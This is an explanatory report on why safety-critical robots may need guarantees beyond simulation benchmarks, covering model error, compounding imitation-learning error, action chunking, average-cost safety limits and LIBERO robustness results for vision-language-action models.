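# Why safety-critical robots need guarantees that survive model error and unfamiliar situations

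## What does it mean for a robot controller to be safe?

A robot controller, usually called a policy in machine learning, is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what its motors do. Engineers have traditionally derived controllers from the physics of the machine. Increasingly, they fit them to data, either by copying demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the controller toward those that earn a higher score. Much of this trial and error takes place in a simulator because real robots are slow, expensive and breakable. Vision-language-action models, among the newest learned controllers, are large neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.

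*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) defines a system as safety-critical when certain failure states, such as a collision that injures someone, are unacceptable. Researchers in both control theory and machine learning work on keeping such robots safe. Control theorists prove properties of systems that have a mathematical description, while machine learning researchers get their results from data. The two groups often mean different things by "safe".

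### A cart and its model

Take a wheeled cart that carries boxes down a straight warehouse aisle and has to stop at a dock in front of a wall. Its state is the set of numbers that describe its motion, here the distance p to the wall and the speed v toward it. Its action u is the braking or acceleration that the controller commands, and the motors can deliver at most 1 m/s² of either. A dynamics model describes how the state changes when the cart acts. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on control methods that use machine learning, write it as

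x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

where k counts time steps (say, tenths of a second), x(k) is the state, u(k) the action, and f the rule that gives the next state. Whatever the designer's model leaves out goes into w(k). That includes outside disturbances, such as a slope in the floor or a push from a passing trolley, and also the model error, the difference between what the model predicts and what the real cart does. The controller is a function u(k) = π(x(k)), or a function of noisy sensor readings when the cart cannot measure its state exactly.

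Suppose the brakes slow the cart at 1 m/s² in the model but at only 0.8 m/s² under a heavy load. In every tenth of a second of full braking, the cart then loses 0.02 m/s less speed than the model predicts. Unlike random noise, this w has the same sign at every step and appears exactly when the cart needs its brakes. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) similarly splits the true dynamics into a part the designer knows and an unknown remainder. One of its examples is a robot carrying a payload whose mass distribution is not known in advance.

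A simulator is a program that computes f repeatedly, starting each step from the state where the last one ended. Its designer chooses what w contains, but on the warehouse floor the slope, the load and the tyres determine w.

### Task success, stability and safety

The cart succeeds at its task if it brings the boxes to the dock in reasonable time. Designers usually express the task as a number to minimise (a cost) or to maximise (a reward).

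Stability concerns a desired state, such as standing still at the dock. The controller is stable if a cart that starts near this state stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the cart also converges to it. When disturbances never stop, control theorists require only that the cart end up in a neighbourhood of the desired state, with a size that depends on the largest disturbance.

Safety concerns constraints, which are conditions the robot must never break. For the cart, the constraint is p ≥ 0, meaning the cart does not touch the wall.

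None of these properties implies the others. A cart that never leaves its charging station breaks no constraints but makes no deliveries. A cart that runs over someone's foot on the way to the dock may still deliver every box on time. If the dock is 30 cm from the wall, a controller that overshoots the dock by 40 cm before settling can be stable and still drive the cart into the wall. Brunke and colleagues list stability among the safety constraints. That is a sensible convention for a drone, which will probably crash if it loses stability, but it obscures the difference between stability and collision avoidance in the case of the overshooting cart.

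Reinforcement learning often combines the task and the safety constraint into one score. In an obstacle-avoidance test from *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots* (Andersson and Doherty, 2019), a simulated robot loses one point per metre from its goal at each step, and up to 500 points for overlapping an obstacle. Such a score penalises collisions but doesn't rule them out. Andersson and Doherty point out that for real robots, avoiding bad outcomes may matter more than reaching the goal.

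### Why obeying a constraint now is not enough

A cart moving toward a wall at 2 m/s, with maximum braking of 1 m/s², needs v²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop. If its distance p from the wall is 1.5 m, it satisfies the collision-free condition p ≥ 0, but it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even under full braking. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through this braking example and distinguishes collision-free states from safe ones. A state is collision-free if the robot is not in an obstacle at that moment. It is safe only if some sequence of permitted actions keeps the robot collision-free for all future time. For a cart moving toward the wall, the safe states are those with p ≥ v²/(2ū), where ū is the strongest braking available.

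Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, but has not yet broken the safety constraint. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car one metre from the kerb at 80 km/h, and labels such states irrecoverable.

So checking only the present moment cannot establish safety. Control theorists instead look for an invariant set, which is a set of states that the robot can always stay within once it is inside. A safety filter can use this set to correct dangerous actions before the motors carry them out. Safety depends on the controller as well as the state. A cart 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s has room to stop, but it will still hit the wall if its controller brakes too late.

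Model error also shifts the boundary of the safe states. If the loaded cart brakes at 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. A cart that starts full braking 2.2 m from the wall is safe according to the model but actually hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s.

### How strong a safety claim can be

Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into levels, and the differences between them are large.

The strongest claim is the worst-case one, that the constraint holds at every step for every disturbance within a stated bound. If the cart's designer assumes that load and slope together never reduce braking by more than 0.2 m/s², the controller must start braking at least v²/(2 × 0.8) from the wall. The drawback is that the cart brakes early on every trip, even when it is empty.

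A probabilistic claim allows for rare failures by requiring only that the constraint hold with probability at least p. To make one, the designer needs some description of how likely different disturbances are, not only how large they can get. Brunke and colleagues state the condition for each constraint at each time step, rather than for a whole run. If a constraint holds with probability 99.9% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of no violation in 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving for the cart, is only about 37%. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher, but it cannot be calculated from the per-step probability alone.

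The weakest of the claims limits an average. The designer assigns a cost c to undesirable events, for instance 1 for every time step in which the cart is in contact with something, and requires that the expected total over a run stay within a budget d:

E[c(x(0), u(0)) + c(x(1), u(1)) + …] ≤ d

Reinforcement learning researchers call a task with such a budget a constrained Markov decision process, and much of their published work on "safe reinforcement learning" aims to satisfy this condition. Brunke and colleagues place this condition at their lowest safety level, where the method encourages the robot to satisfy the constraint but doesn't guarantee that it will.

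A controller can meet a limit on average cost and still have a dangerous run. Suppose a cart makes 100 runs, 99 with no cost and one with a cost of 100. The average is 1, so the controller meets a limit of 1. If each tenth of a second of contact adds a cost of 1, the cart spent ten seconds of that one run pushing against an obstacle or a person. Another controller that brushes the shelving for a tenth of a second on every run has the same average. The violation rate, the share of runs in which the robot breaks a constraint, is 1% for the first controller and 100% for the second, but neither measure shows how bad the worst run was. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety as a limit on expected cost and notes that this does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit.

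Experiments show the same problem. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran trained controllers 100 times each on navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tests, with a cost budget of 25 per run. In one task, a simple robot steers to goals among hazards. Controllers trained on it with constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm designed to keep the average cost within budget, had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139. These controllers also performed the task poorly. The algorithms that performed it well had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they exceeded the budget even on average. In each of nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of runs exceeded the budget.

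These results come from one to four training runs per combination, and they do not show that every method with an average budget has a dangerous tail. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming found controllers that performed well and kept their worst tenth within the budget. Some of these were trained only to limit the average, using a stricter budget than the one applied in the test.

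Work on vision-language-action models has adopted the average-cost definition of safety. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, presents the training method SafeVLA as a constrained Markov decision process with a budget for each kind of safety cost. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), current methods of this type often leave some violations in place or make the robot overly cautious. Its proposed alternative cut cumulative safety cost by 57% on average across five benchmarks. This is a real improvement, but a lower total does not limit what can happen in a single run.

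There is a reasonable case for limiting average harm. Schoellig and colleagues observe that strict constraints can be impossible to satisfy, or can make a robot far too cautious, when its surroundings are uncertain. Limiting the average is probably right for small harms that add up, such as tyre wear. Collisions with people are different because runs without a collision do nothing to offset them.

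### Guarantees, benchmarks and the claim

A guarantee is a proved statement that a safety constraint holds, always or with a stated probability, if certain assumptions are true. For example, we might prove that the cart never touches the wall if it starts far enough away, its brakes always slow it by at least 0.8 m/s², its distance sensor is never wrong by more than 5 cm, its controller acts on time and the wall stays where it is. The proof covers every case that fits these assumptions, including untested ones, but no others. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from that model.

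The most difficult assumption in a safety guarantee is usually the disturbance bound, the largest model error and outside disturbance that the guarantee allows for. Fisac and colleagues explain that a large bound shrinks the region in which the robot may operate freely, while a small one may not cover what the real robot does, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Without a bound, the designer has no proof. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026), for example, offers a way to check a planned sequence of actions before a robot carries it out, but the user must first supply a limit on how quickly the model error can change from one state or action to another. Schoellig and colleagues note in their comparison of methods that reinforcement learning without a dynamics model offers no guarantee of its own.

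A simulation benchmark measures how a controller performs on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed simulator, with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks are inexpensive and repeatable, and unlike proofs, they work on any controller, including a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody knows how to analyse. But the result applies only to the conditions tested, which tend to be narrower than the ones robots meet.

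This report examines the claim that safety-critical robots need guarantees that hold despite model error and across more situations than simulation benchmarks contain. Andersson and Doherty made an early version of this argument in 2019, warning of a "curse of simulation" in which researchers develop algorithms that excel mainly inside the simulator. The two parts of the claim, about model error and about the range of situations, need different evidence.

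One part of safety concerns model error. For example, a cart may drive down the aisle it was designed for, but with weaker brakes than the simulator's. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* states that behaviour that is safe in simulation can become unsafe on hardware. How often this happens, and how badly, depends on how errors build up as the robot moves.

The other part is about situations outside the benchmark. The model of the brakes may be exact, but someone has left a ladder across the aisle, or a child runs out from behind a shelf, and no test included either. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) say in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots working outside controlled factory settings will inevitably meet novel situations, and that nobody can list them all in advance. Measuring the brakes more carefully doesn't help with the ladder. A guarantee may not help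 either, because the proof for the cart assumed a wall and an otherwise empty aisle.

Whether safety-critical robots need such guarantees is contested. An engineer can accept that every model is somewhat wrong and every benchmark too narrow, and still hold that training in widely varied simulations, followed by enough testing on real robots, makes a controller safe enough without proof.

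## How does a small model error become a large trajectory error?

In each tenth of a second of braking, the loaded cart slows by 0.02 m/s less than the model predicts. If it starts full braking at 2 m/s, the model predicts that it will stop after two seconds, but the real cart is then still moving at 0.4 m/s and has gone 40 cm further than predicted. How far a robot strays from its predicted path depends on how much error each step adds and on whether the system magnifies or shrinks existing error.

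### The basic bound

When the controller π chooses the action, the model predicts the next state as F(x) = f(x, π(x), 0). Bounding the trajectory error requires two assumptions. The first is that the real robot and the model, starting from the same state, end up at most e apart after one step. The second is that if two states are a distance d apart, F takes them to states at most L × d apart.

Let d(k) be the distance between the real and the predicted state after k steps, with d(0) = 0. Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most e:

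d(k+1) ≤ L d(k) + e

So d(1) ≤ e, d(2) ≤ Le + e, d(3) ≤ L²e + Le + e, and in general

d(k) ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) = e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the fraction has no value, but the sum is simply ke. With e = 1 mm, the bound comes to:

| L | after 10 steps | after 50 steps | after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 1.16 m | 138 m |
| 1 | 10 mm | 50 mm | 100 mm |
| 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 9.9 mm | 10 mm |

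If L is below 1, the error never exceeds e/(1 − L), here 10 mm, however long the robot runs. If L is 1.1, the error eventually doubles about every seven steps. Reducing L below 1 would then help much more than halving the simulator's error per step, which would give the robot only about seven more steps before it is equally far off course.

These figures are upper bounds. They assume that every new error pushes in the worst direction and that the system magnifies errors by the full factor L everywhere. Real errors partly cancel, and an arm with a reach of one metre cannot be 138 m from where it should be. Planners can use bounds like this to set a robot's distance from obstacles, and a loose bound makes that distance larger than necessary.

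### Why real errors can jump

The bound describes smooth error growth, but contact between objects can make the error grow abruptly. When a gripper lowers a peg toward a hole with 1 mm of clearance on each side, a peg 0.9 mm off centre goes in, but one 1.1 mm off lands on the rim. The two trajectories differ by 0.2 mm before contact and by the depth of the hole a moment later, so any L that covers this step must be very large. Friction also has a threshold, since a box stays still until the push exceeds the maximum static friction and then slides.

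Simulators are weakest at these points. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that in real contacts, materials deform, friction changes with speed, and objects switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators usually replace this behavior with point contacts, simplified friction or springs and dampers. The paper also lists errors unrelated to contact. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a real robot may have less torque than the model predicts just when it accelerates hardest. Even a simulator with the right equations advances in finite time steps, which introduces small integration errors that can accumulate over a long task.

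Measurement delay can cause a controller's corrections to create new errors. With current measurements, a controller that removes 90% of the measured error at every step reduces a 1 mm error to 0.001 mm in three steps. If the measurements are two steps old, the controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed, and the robot swings from side to side by a growing amount. A model that omits the delay predicts that the same controller will quickly shrink the error.

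### How feedback shrinks errors

With no delay, that controller has an L of 0.1. This kind of feedback is the main reason robots with inaccurate models work at all, and control theory has two standard ways to express its effect.

Input-to-state stability compares the robot with a desired state x̄. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues give, a robot has this property if

‖x(k) − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x̄‖, k) + γ(max ‖w(j)‖)

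where the maximum runs over all steps j before k. The term β fades to zero as time passes, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The term γ depends on the largest disturbance so far, which includes the model error, and is zero if there is none. For a system with L = 0.9, β is 0.9^k times the initial distance and γ is ten times the largest disturbance.

Incremental stability compares two trajectories with each other, such as the predicted path and the real one. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a version in which two trajectories x and x′, with actions u and u′, satisfy

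‖x(k) − x′(k)‖ ≤ Cρ^k ‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ + C Σ ρ^(k−1−j) ‖u(j) − u′(j)‖

with the sum over all j from 0 to k − 1, ρ between 0 and 1, and C at least 1. The effect of a wrong action shrinks by a factor ρ at each later step. If no action is ever wrong by more than e, the trajectories stay within Ce/(1 − ρ) of each other once the initial difference has faded, which has the same shape as the limit in the basic bound. The constant C leaves room for an error to grow for a while before it shrinks.

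Feedback can correct an error only if the controller can measure it and has spare power to correct it. The loaded cart's controller may well measure that the cart is slowing too little, but it is already braking as hard as the motors allow. If it had planned to brake at 0.6 m/s², it could have braked harder when the load turned out to be heavy, but it would have had to start braking 3.3 m from the wall instead of 2 m.

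### When the controller is the source of the error

A learned controller adds its own errors, even when the designer understands the robot's physics perfectly. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, fits a function from the states an expert visited to the actions the expert took there. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small action error moves the robot into a state that the demonstrations hardly cover, where the controller makes a larger error, and the errors compound.

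In the classic 2010 analysis, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that the expected cost of compounding errors grows with the square of the number of steps T, as *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) recounts. Suppose that on the expert's path the learned controller chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and that the cost of each step is at most 1. The chance of leaving the path at any particular step is at most ε, and the total cost after that is at most T. The controller can leave the path at any of T steps, so the extra cost is at most εT². Quadratic growth is a problem for long tasks, but it is much slower than exponential growth.

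In this argument, each action is either right or wrong, which suits a program that picks chess moves. But motor commands are continuous, and a learner almost never reproduces one exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's average error can approach zero as its data grow while the probability that its action differs from the expert's remains 1. With ε = 1, the classic bound εT² becomes T², which is uninformative because the cost cannot exceed T. Rounding the actions to a finite set, the approach in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), makes it possible to count actions as right or wrong again. But Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can themselves compound exponentially.

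Their main result concerns a setting that looks easy. The dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic, and the system is incrementally stable both when nobody controls it and when the expert does. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each, but it doesn't know the dynamics and cannot practise or ask the expert for more. It must also produce a "simple" controller, meaning one whose average action depends only on the current state and varies smoothly with it, and whose random noise, if any, has the same distribution in every state.

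Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to a small amount. For any method that produces simple controllers, at least one problem in the family gives an error in operation of at least 1.05^H times that amount, up to a constant factor and a ceiling that depends on the controller's smoothness. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every learning method that uses only the recorded data, including offline reinforcement learning.

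The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. Both have two directions of motion, say forward and sideways, and near the target the demonstrations contain only forward motion. The learner can therefore copy the expert's response to forward errors but has no data about sideways ones. If a is the strength of its response to a sideways error, then with one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies that error by 1.4 + a in one system and by a − 0.9 in the other. These two numbers are 2.3 apart, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. For any a, the error grows by at least 15% per step in one of the systems. A controller that did nothing would leave both systems stable, but it would not copy the expert's forward response.

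In simulations of their constructed system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that behaviour cloning got worse in operation as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned controller they tried. They designed the system as a worst case, and most robots are unlikely to resemble it, but the result shows that low error on demonstration data does not limit the error in operation. The result also depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics, since a learner that knew them could restrict itself to controllers that keep the system stable.

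The result is stronger for systems that are unstable without control, such as a hovering drone or a standing humanoid. In some of these problems, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid an error that grows like 2^H, again up to a ceiling, even if the expert stabilises the system perfectly. That is a factor of about a thousand after ten steps. A more flexible controller, or one with a memory of past states, doesn't help.

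### Carrying out several actions at once

Many modern controllers avoid some of this error growth by action chunking, in which they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several before observing again. The robot corrects itself less often, but this can help because feedback from a badly fitted controller can make errors grow. If the system is incrementally stable without feedback, errors shrink during a chunk, and a long enough chunk shrinks them more than the next decision can magnify them.

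Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks are long enough, the squared trajectory error stays within a constant multiple of the squared imitation error, however long the task is. The chunks can still be short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The theorem assumes the system is stable without feedback from the learned controller. Many robot arms meet this condition by using a separate low-level controller that tracks commanded positions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

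In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on several sets of simulated manipulation tasks. On one set, Libero-10, chunking raised the success rate from 19.8% to 88.7%. A controller that chose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, reached 86.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from using older observations, because errors have had less time to push the robot away from the demonstrated states. In their analysis, error can grow like 2^H for a controller that uses the current state, and the bound falls to (k+1)^(H/k) with chunks or delays of k steps. For H = 50 and k = 10, it falls from about 10^15 to about 160,000, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee.

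Using old observations didn't match chunking on every task. When the robot had to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it, it succeeded 28.0% of the time with single actions, 51.6% with the delay and 75.2% with chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to an averaging effect, since a chunked controller learns to predict each action from observations of several different ages.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the chunking theorem's assumption that robot tasks absorb small errors. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal disturbed one action, usually by about the size of a trained controller's typical error, and tracked the deviation. When the robot carried out the rest of its actions without correction, the deviation clearly shrank over 24 steps in at most 5.5% of the states in any task. It clearly grew in 3% to 31% of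 states, depending on the task, and in the rest the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Over the first eight steps, it clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states. Choosing a fresh action at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

So the errors rose quickly and then tended to level off. In four of Goyal's tasks, the median growth rate over the first eight steps of the controllers' own chunks was 8% to 12% per step, close to the L = 1.1 of the earlier example. In recorded runs on the same tasks, the median rate was only about 2% per step over 24 steps. Extrapolating the early rate to 50 steps would greatly exaggerate the danger. But these results give little support to the assumption that the system reliably absorbs errors before the next decision.

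Chunking also creates a safety risk that success rates don't measure. A cart that moves at 2 m/s and carries out half a second of actions without a new observation travels a metre before it can respond to someone stepping into the aisle.

### Better data, richer controllers and help from the expert

Another remedy is to record how the expert recovers from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions the robot carries out, but record the actions the expert intended. They then train on a mixture of these noisy demonstrations and ordinary ones. If the expert can stabilise the robot and both the dynamics and the controllers are smooth, the resulting error grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, even when the robot is unstable by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations that are already spread widely enough around the expert's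 usual path. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated running tasks, adding noise worked about as well as repeatedly consulting the expert. The method is less suitable for surgical robots and other machines where a random push could do harm, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit highly dexterous tasks.

Richer controllers can also avoid the lower bound for stable systems. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a robot whose error is multiplied at each step by either ρ or −ρ, where ρ is above 1 and the sign is unknown. No smooth controller that uses only the current state can handle both cases, but a controller with memory can infer the sign from one step and then cancel the error completely. In their simulations, diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning.

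In another of their examples, the controller picks one of the two possible corrections at random at each step, so the error either vanishes or is multiplied by 2ρ. If ρ is 1.1, the error has vanished after ten steps in all but one run in 1,024. In that run it has grown to about 2,700 times its original size, turning 1 mm into 2.7 m. Such a controller would do very well in most tests but could still hurt someone.

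The expert can also stay involved during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced one such method, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). In each round, the learned controller runs, the expert supplies the correct actions for the states the controller reaches, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. The three proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the controllers performs well in the states it visits itself. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Outside robotics, *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov--Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that training on the learner's own states reduces error growth in a plasma from exponential to polynomial.

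On simulated walking robots, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning's error depended strongly on task length, while DAgger's depended on it less. Its results suggest that a mismatch between what the expert does and what the learner can represent may matter more than a shortage of demonstrations. If so, recording more of the same data won't remove the problem. DAgger, however, requires an imperfect controller to drive the robot during training, so a safety-critical robot needs protection while it trains.

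### Evidence from air hockey

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge tested how much model error matters in a fast task. Liu, Günster and colleagues ran the competition at a machine learning conference in 2023 and describe it in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024). Teams programmed a seven-jointed robot arm to hit, stop and reposition a puck. They had an ideal simulator, but the organisers scored them in a modified one whose imperfections the teams could observe only through limited trials. Fifty times a second, each team's controller sent desired joint positions and speeds to a separate tracking controller, which moved the arm.

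Liu and colleagues added imperfections to the ideal simulator one at a time to see which ones reduced success most. An inaccurate model of the arm made little difference, because the tracking controller corrected most of the resulting error. Measurement noise also had a limited effect, since most teams filtered it. Success fell much more when airflow disturbed the puck or when the system lost track of the puck.

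This result fits the account of feedback above. Sensors in the joints measure every deviation of the arm, and the motors can correct it at once. Nothing steers the puck after it leaves the mallet, so a one-degree error in its direction puts it 17 mm off course after a metre. When the tracking system loses the puck, the controller has no new measurement to respond to. An engineer could reasonably cite this result to argue that researchers worry too much about exact robot models.

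The comparison was limited, however, because it was between two simulators and included only a few teams. It also measured task success, not how often the robots broke safety constraints, such as keeping the mallet within 2 cm of the table's height. When Liu and colleagues moved the three best entries to real robots, all three performed considerably worse. Sensing, computing and acting together took about 40 ms, or two control steps, a delay that was absent from the controllers' training. Motions that were reasonable in simulation could become unsafe on the real robots, so the organisers added a safety layer to protect the equipment.

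### When divergence is a real threat

An error becomes dangerous if it causes a violation before it is corrected. The air hockey robots have a 2 cm margin. If each step adds a new error of 1 mm and L is 0.9, the total error never reaches that margin. If L is 1.1, the bound guarantees only 11 steps within the margin, or 0.22 seconds at 50 steps per second. A sensor that drops out for a quarter of a second could then cause a violation.

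Divergence is mostly a minor concern for a slow arm moving through free space under a good tracking controller, and a rough model is enough. The danger is much greater for a drone or a walking robot, which falls if its corrections stop or come too late. It is also greater when motors are at their limits, when the robot makes or breaks contact, and when a learned controller reaches states that its training data do not cover.

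Aljalbout and colleagues point out that an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, because a controller that tolerates the differences between the simulator and the real robot can still transfer. This supports the case for training and testing, but the designer still has to show that the controller tolerates those differences. A more accurate model of the arm is not enough to show this. The designer needs evidence about the complete loop of robot, sensors, delays and controller, including when a sensor fails or a motor reaches its force limit.

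## How much narrower are simulation benchmarks than the conditions robots meet?

Much of the published evidence about learned controllers comes from simulation benchmarks. Vision-language-action models are usually tested on LIBERO, released in 2023, in which a simulated arm works at a table and follows written instructions such as "put the wine bottle on the rack". LIBERO has 40 tasks in four suites. In the standard test, the controller attempts each task from 50 starting states, for a total of 2,000 runs.

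### What a standard benchmark holds fixed

A benchmark has to hold most things fixed so that different laboratories can compare their results. A working robot has no such protection:

| Condition | Standard benchmark | Working robot |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The same masses and friction in every run | Loads vary, tyres and joints wear |
| Delay | The simulator waits while the controller computes | The world keeps moving |
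| Sensors | Clean images from a fixed camera | Glare, blur, lost frames, a knocked camera |
| Object positions | Close to those in training | Wherever people leave things |
| Events | Only the robot moves anything | People walk past, objects slip |
| Training and test | The same tasks, objects and instructions | Tasks and objects that no demonstration contained |

LIBERO's test tasks are especially close to its training tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test task typically has the same instruction, surroundings, objects and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice in the images. A controller can therefore score well by repeating movements from its training data with slight adjustments.

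### Disturbances in an early safety benchmark

Researchers were adding disturbances to benchmarks before LIBERO existed. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym*, a test suite with three simple machines: a cart that balances a pole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Users can randomise the starting state and physical properties such as mass and pole length. They can also add noise or sudden jolts to the controller's actions and measurements and apply outside forces such as wind, but the listed disturbances do not include delay.

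The vertical drone's acceleration is T/m − g, where T is the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the drone is 10% heavier than in its model, the thrust calculated for hovering is too small, and the drone accelerates downward at about 0.9 m/s² until feedback corrects the error.

Yuan and colleagues criticized earlier suites partly for missing disturbances. OpenAI's Safety Gym varied the starting state but not the robot's physical properties, though a suite from Google already disturbed actions, measurements and physics. The main objection was that neither suite gave users the equations of the dynamics and constraints in a form their algorithms could use. Control theorists need those equations, so they could not easily run their methods on the same tests as reinforcement learning researchers.

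The suite also showed that resistance to one disturbance does not always carry over to another. A controller trained against an opponent that interfered with its actions coped well with noisy actions but less well with a pole of the wrong length.

### What happened when the objects moved

Several recent models complete almost every standard LIBERO run. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports a 99.0% success rate and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports a rate of 98.9%.

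In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested how much modest changes reduce this success. They altered the objects' appearance or position, the instruction, the task or the background, and ran three well-known vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Models that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks dropped sharply when the objects' positions changed. On one suite, OpenVLA and π0 failed every run, while π0.5 succeeded in 38%.

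When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup but still told the model to fetch the dressing, it grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with meaningless letters hardly changed the arm's movement.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised movements, but *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, says that such observations do not establish memorisation as the cause. The practical problem for a robot near people is similar either way, because the arm goes where the object used to be.

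Scores have since risen, but some models still often fail when objects are moved. The model in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeded in 93% of LIBERO-PRO runs with reworded instructions but only 18% with moved objects. The model in *Beyond Which* averaged 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) lists an average of 82.4% for a system in which a general-purpose coding agent directs a robot controller.

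### Ten thousand variants

Also in October 2025, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, which vary the object layout, camera viewpoint, starting pose of the arm, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The success rate of π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera viewpoint changed and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

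Some of the better results were misleading. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, lost only 16 points when the wording of the instructions changed, because the instructions had little effect on what it did. On one suite it did about as well with no instruction at all, and when Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell nearly to zero.

The stronger models of 2026 score between 80% and 88% on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that scored 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus and 96.8% on standard LIBERO. *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 82.5% and 99.0%, and *Beyond Which* reports 88.2% and 98.9%. This is rapid progress from the original comparison, where the best model scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus before any extra training.

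Success also depends on what changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model succeeded in 96.2% of runs with a changed starting pose but in only 58.4% with a changed object layout. It gives the model's overall score as 87.8%, although weighting the seven category scores by the number of variants in each gives about 83%. The same comparison includes a 2026 model that scored 97.6% on standard LIBERO but 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus.

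LIBERO-Plus tests each variant once, which is enough to estimate an average but not to tell whether a controller handles a particular variant reliably. It varies seven factors, none of which changes the physics or adds a delay.

### Changes before a run and changes during it

*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, separates two kinds of change. A static shift is in place before the robot starts and lasts for the whole run, for example a camera mounted at a different angle. A runtime shift happens at a chosen stage of the task, for example when the target slides away as the gripper approaches. The benchmark has 22 static and 20 runtime shifts. Its developers used them to test 17 controllers on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each suite. These are the average success rates of six of the controllers:

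| Controller | No change | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

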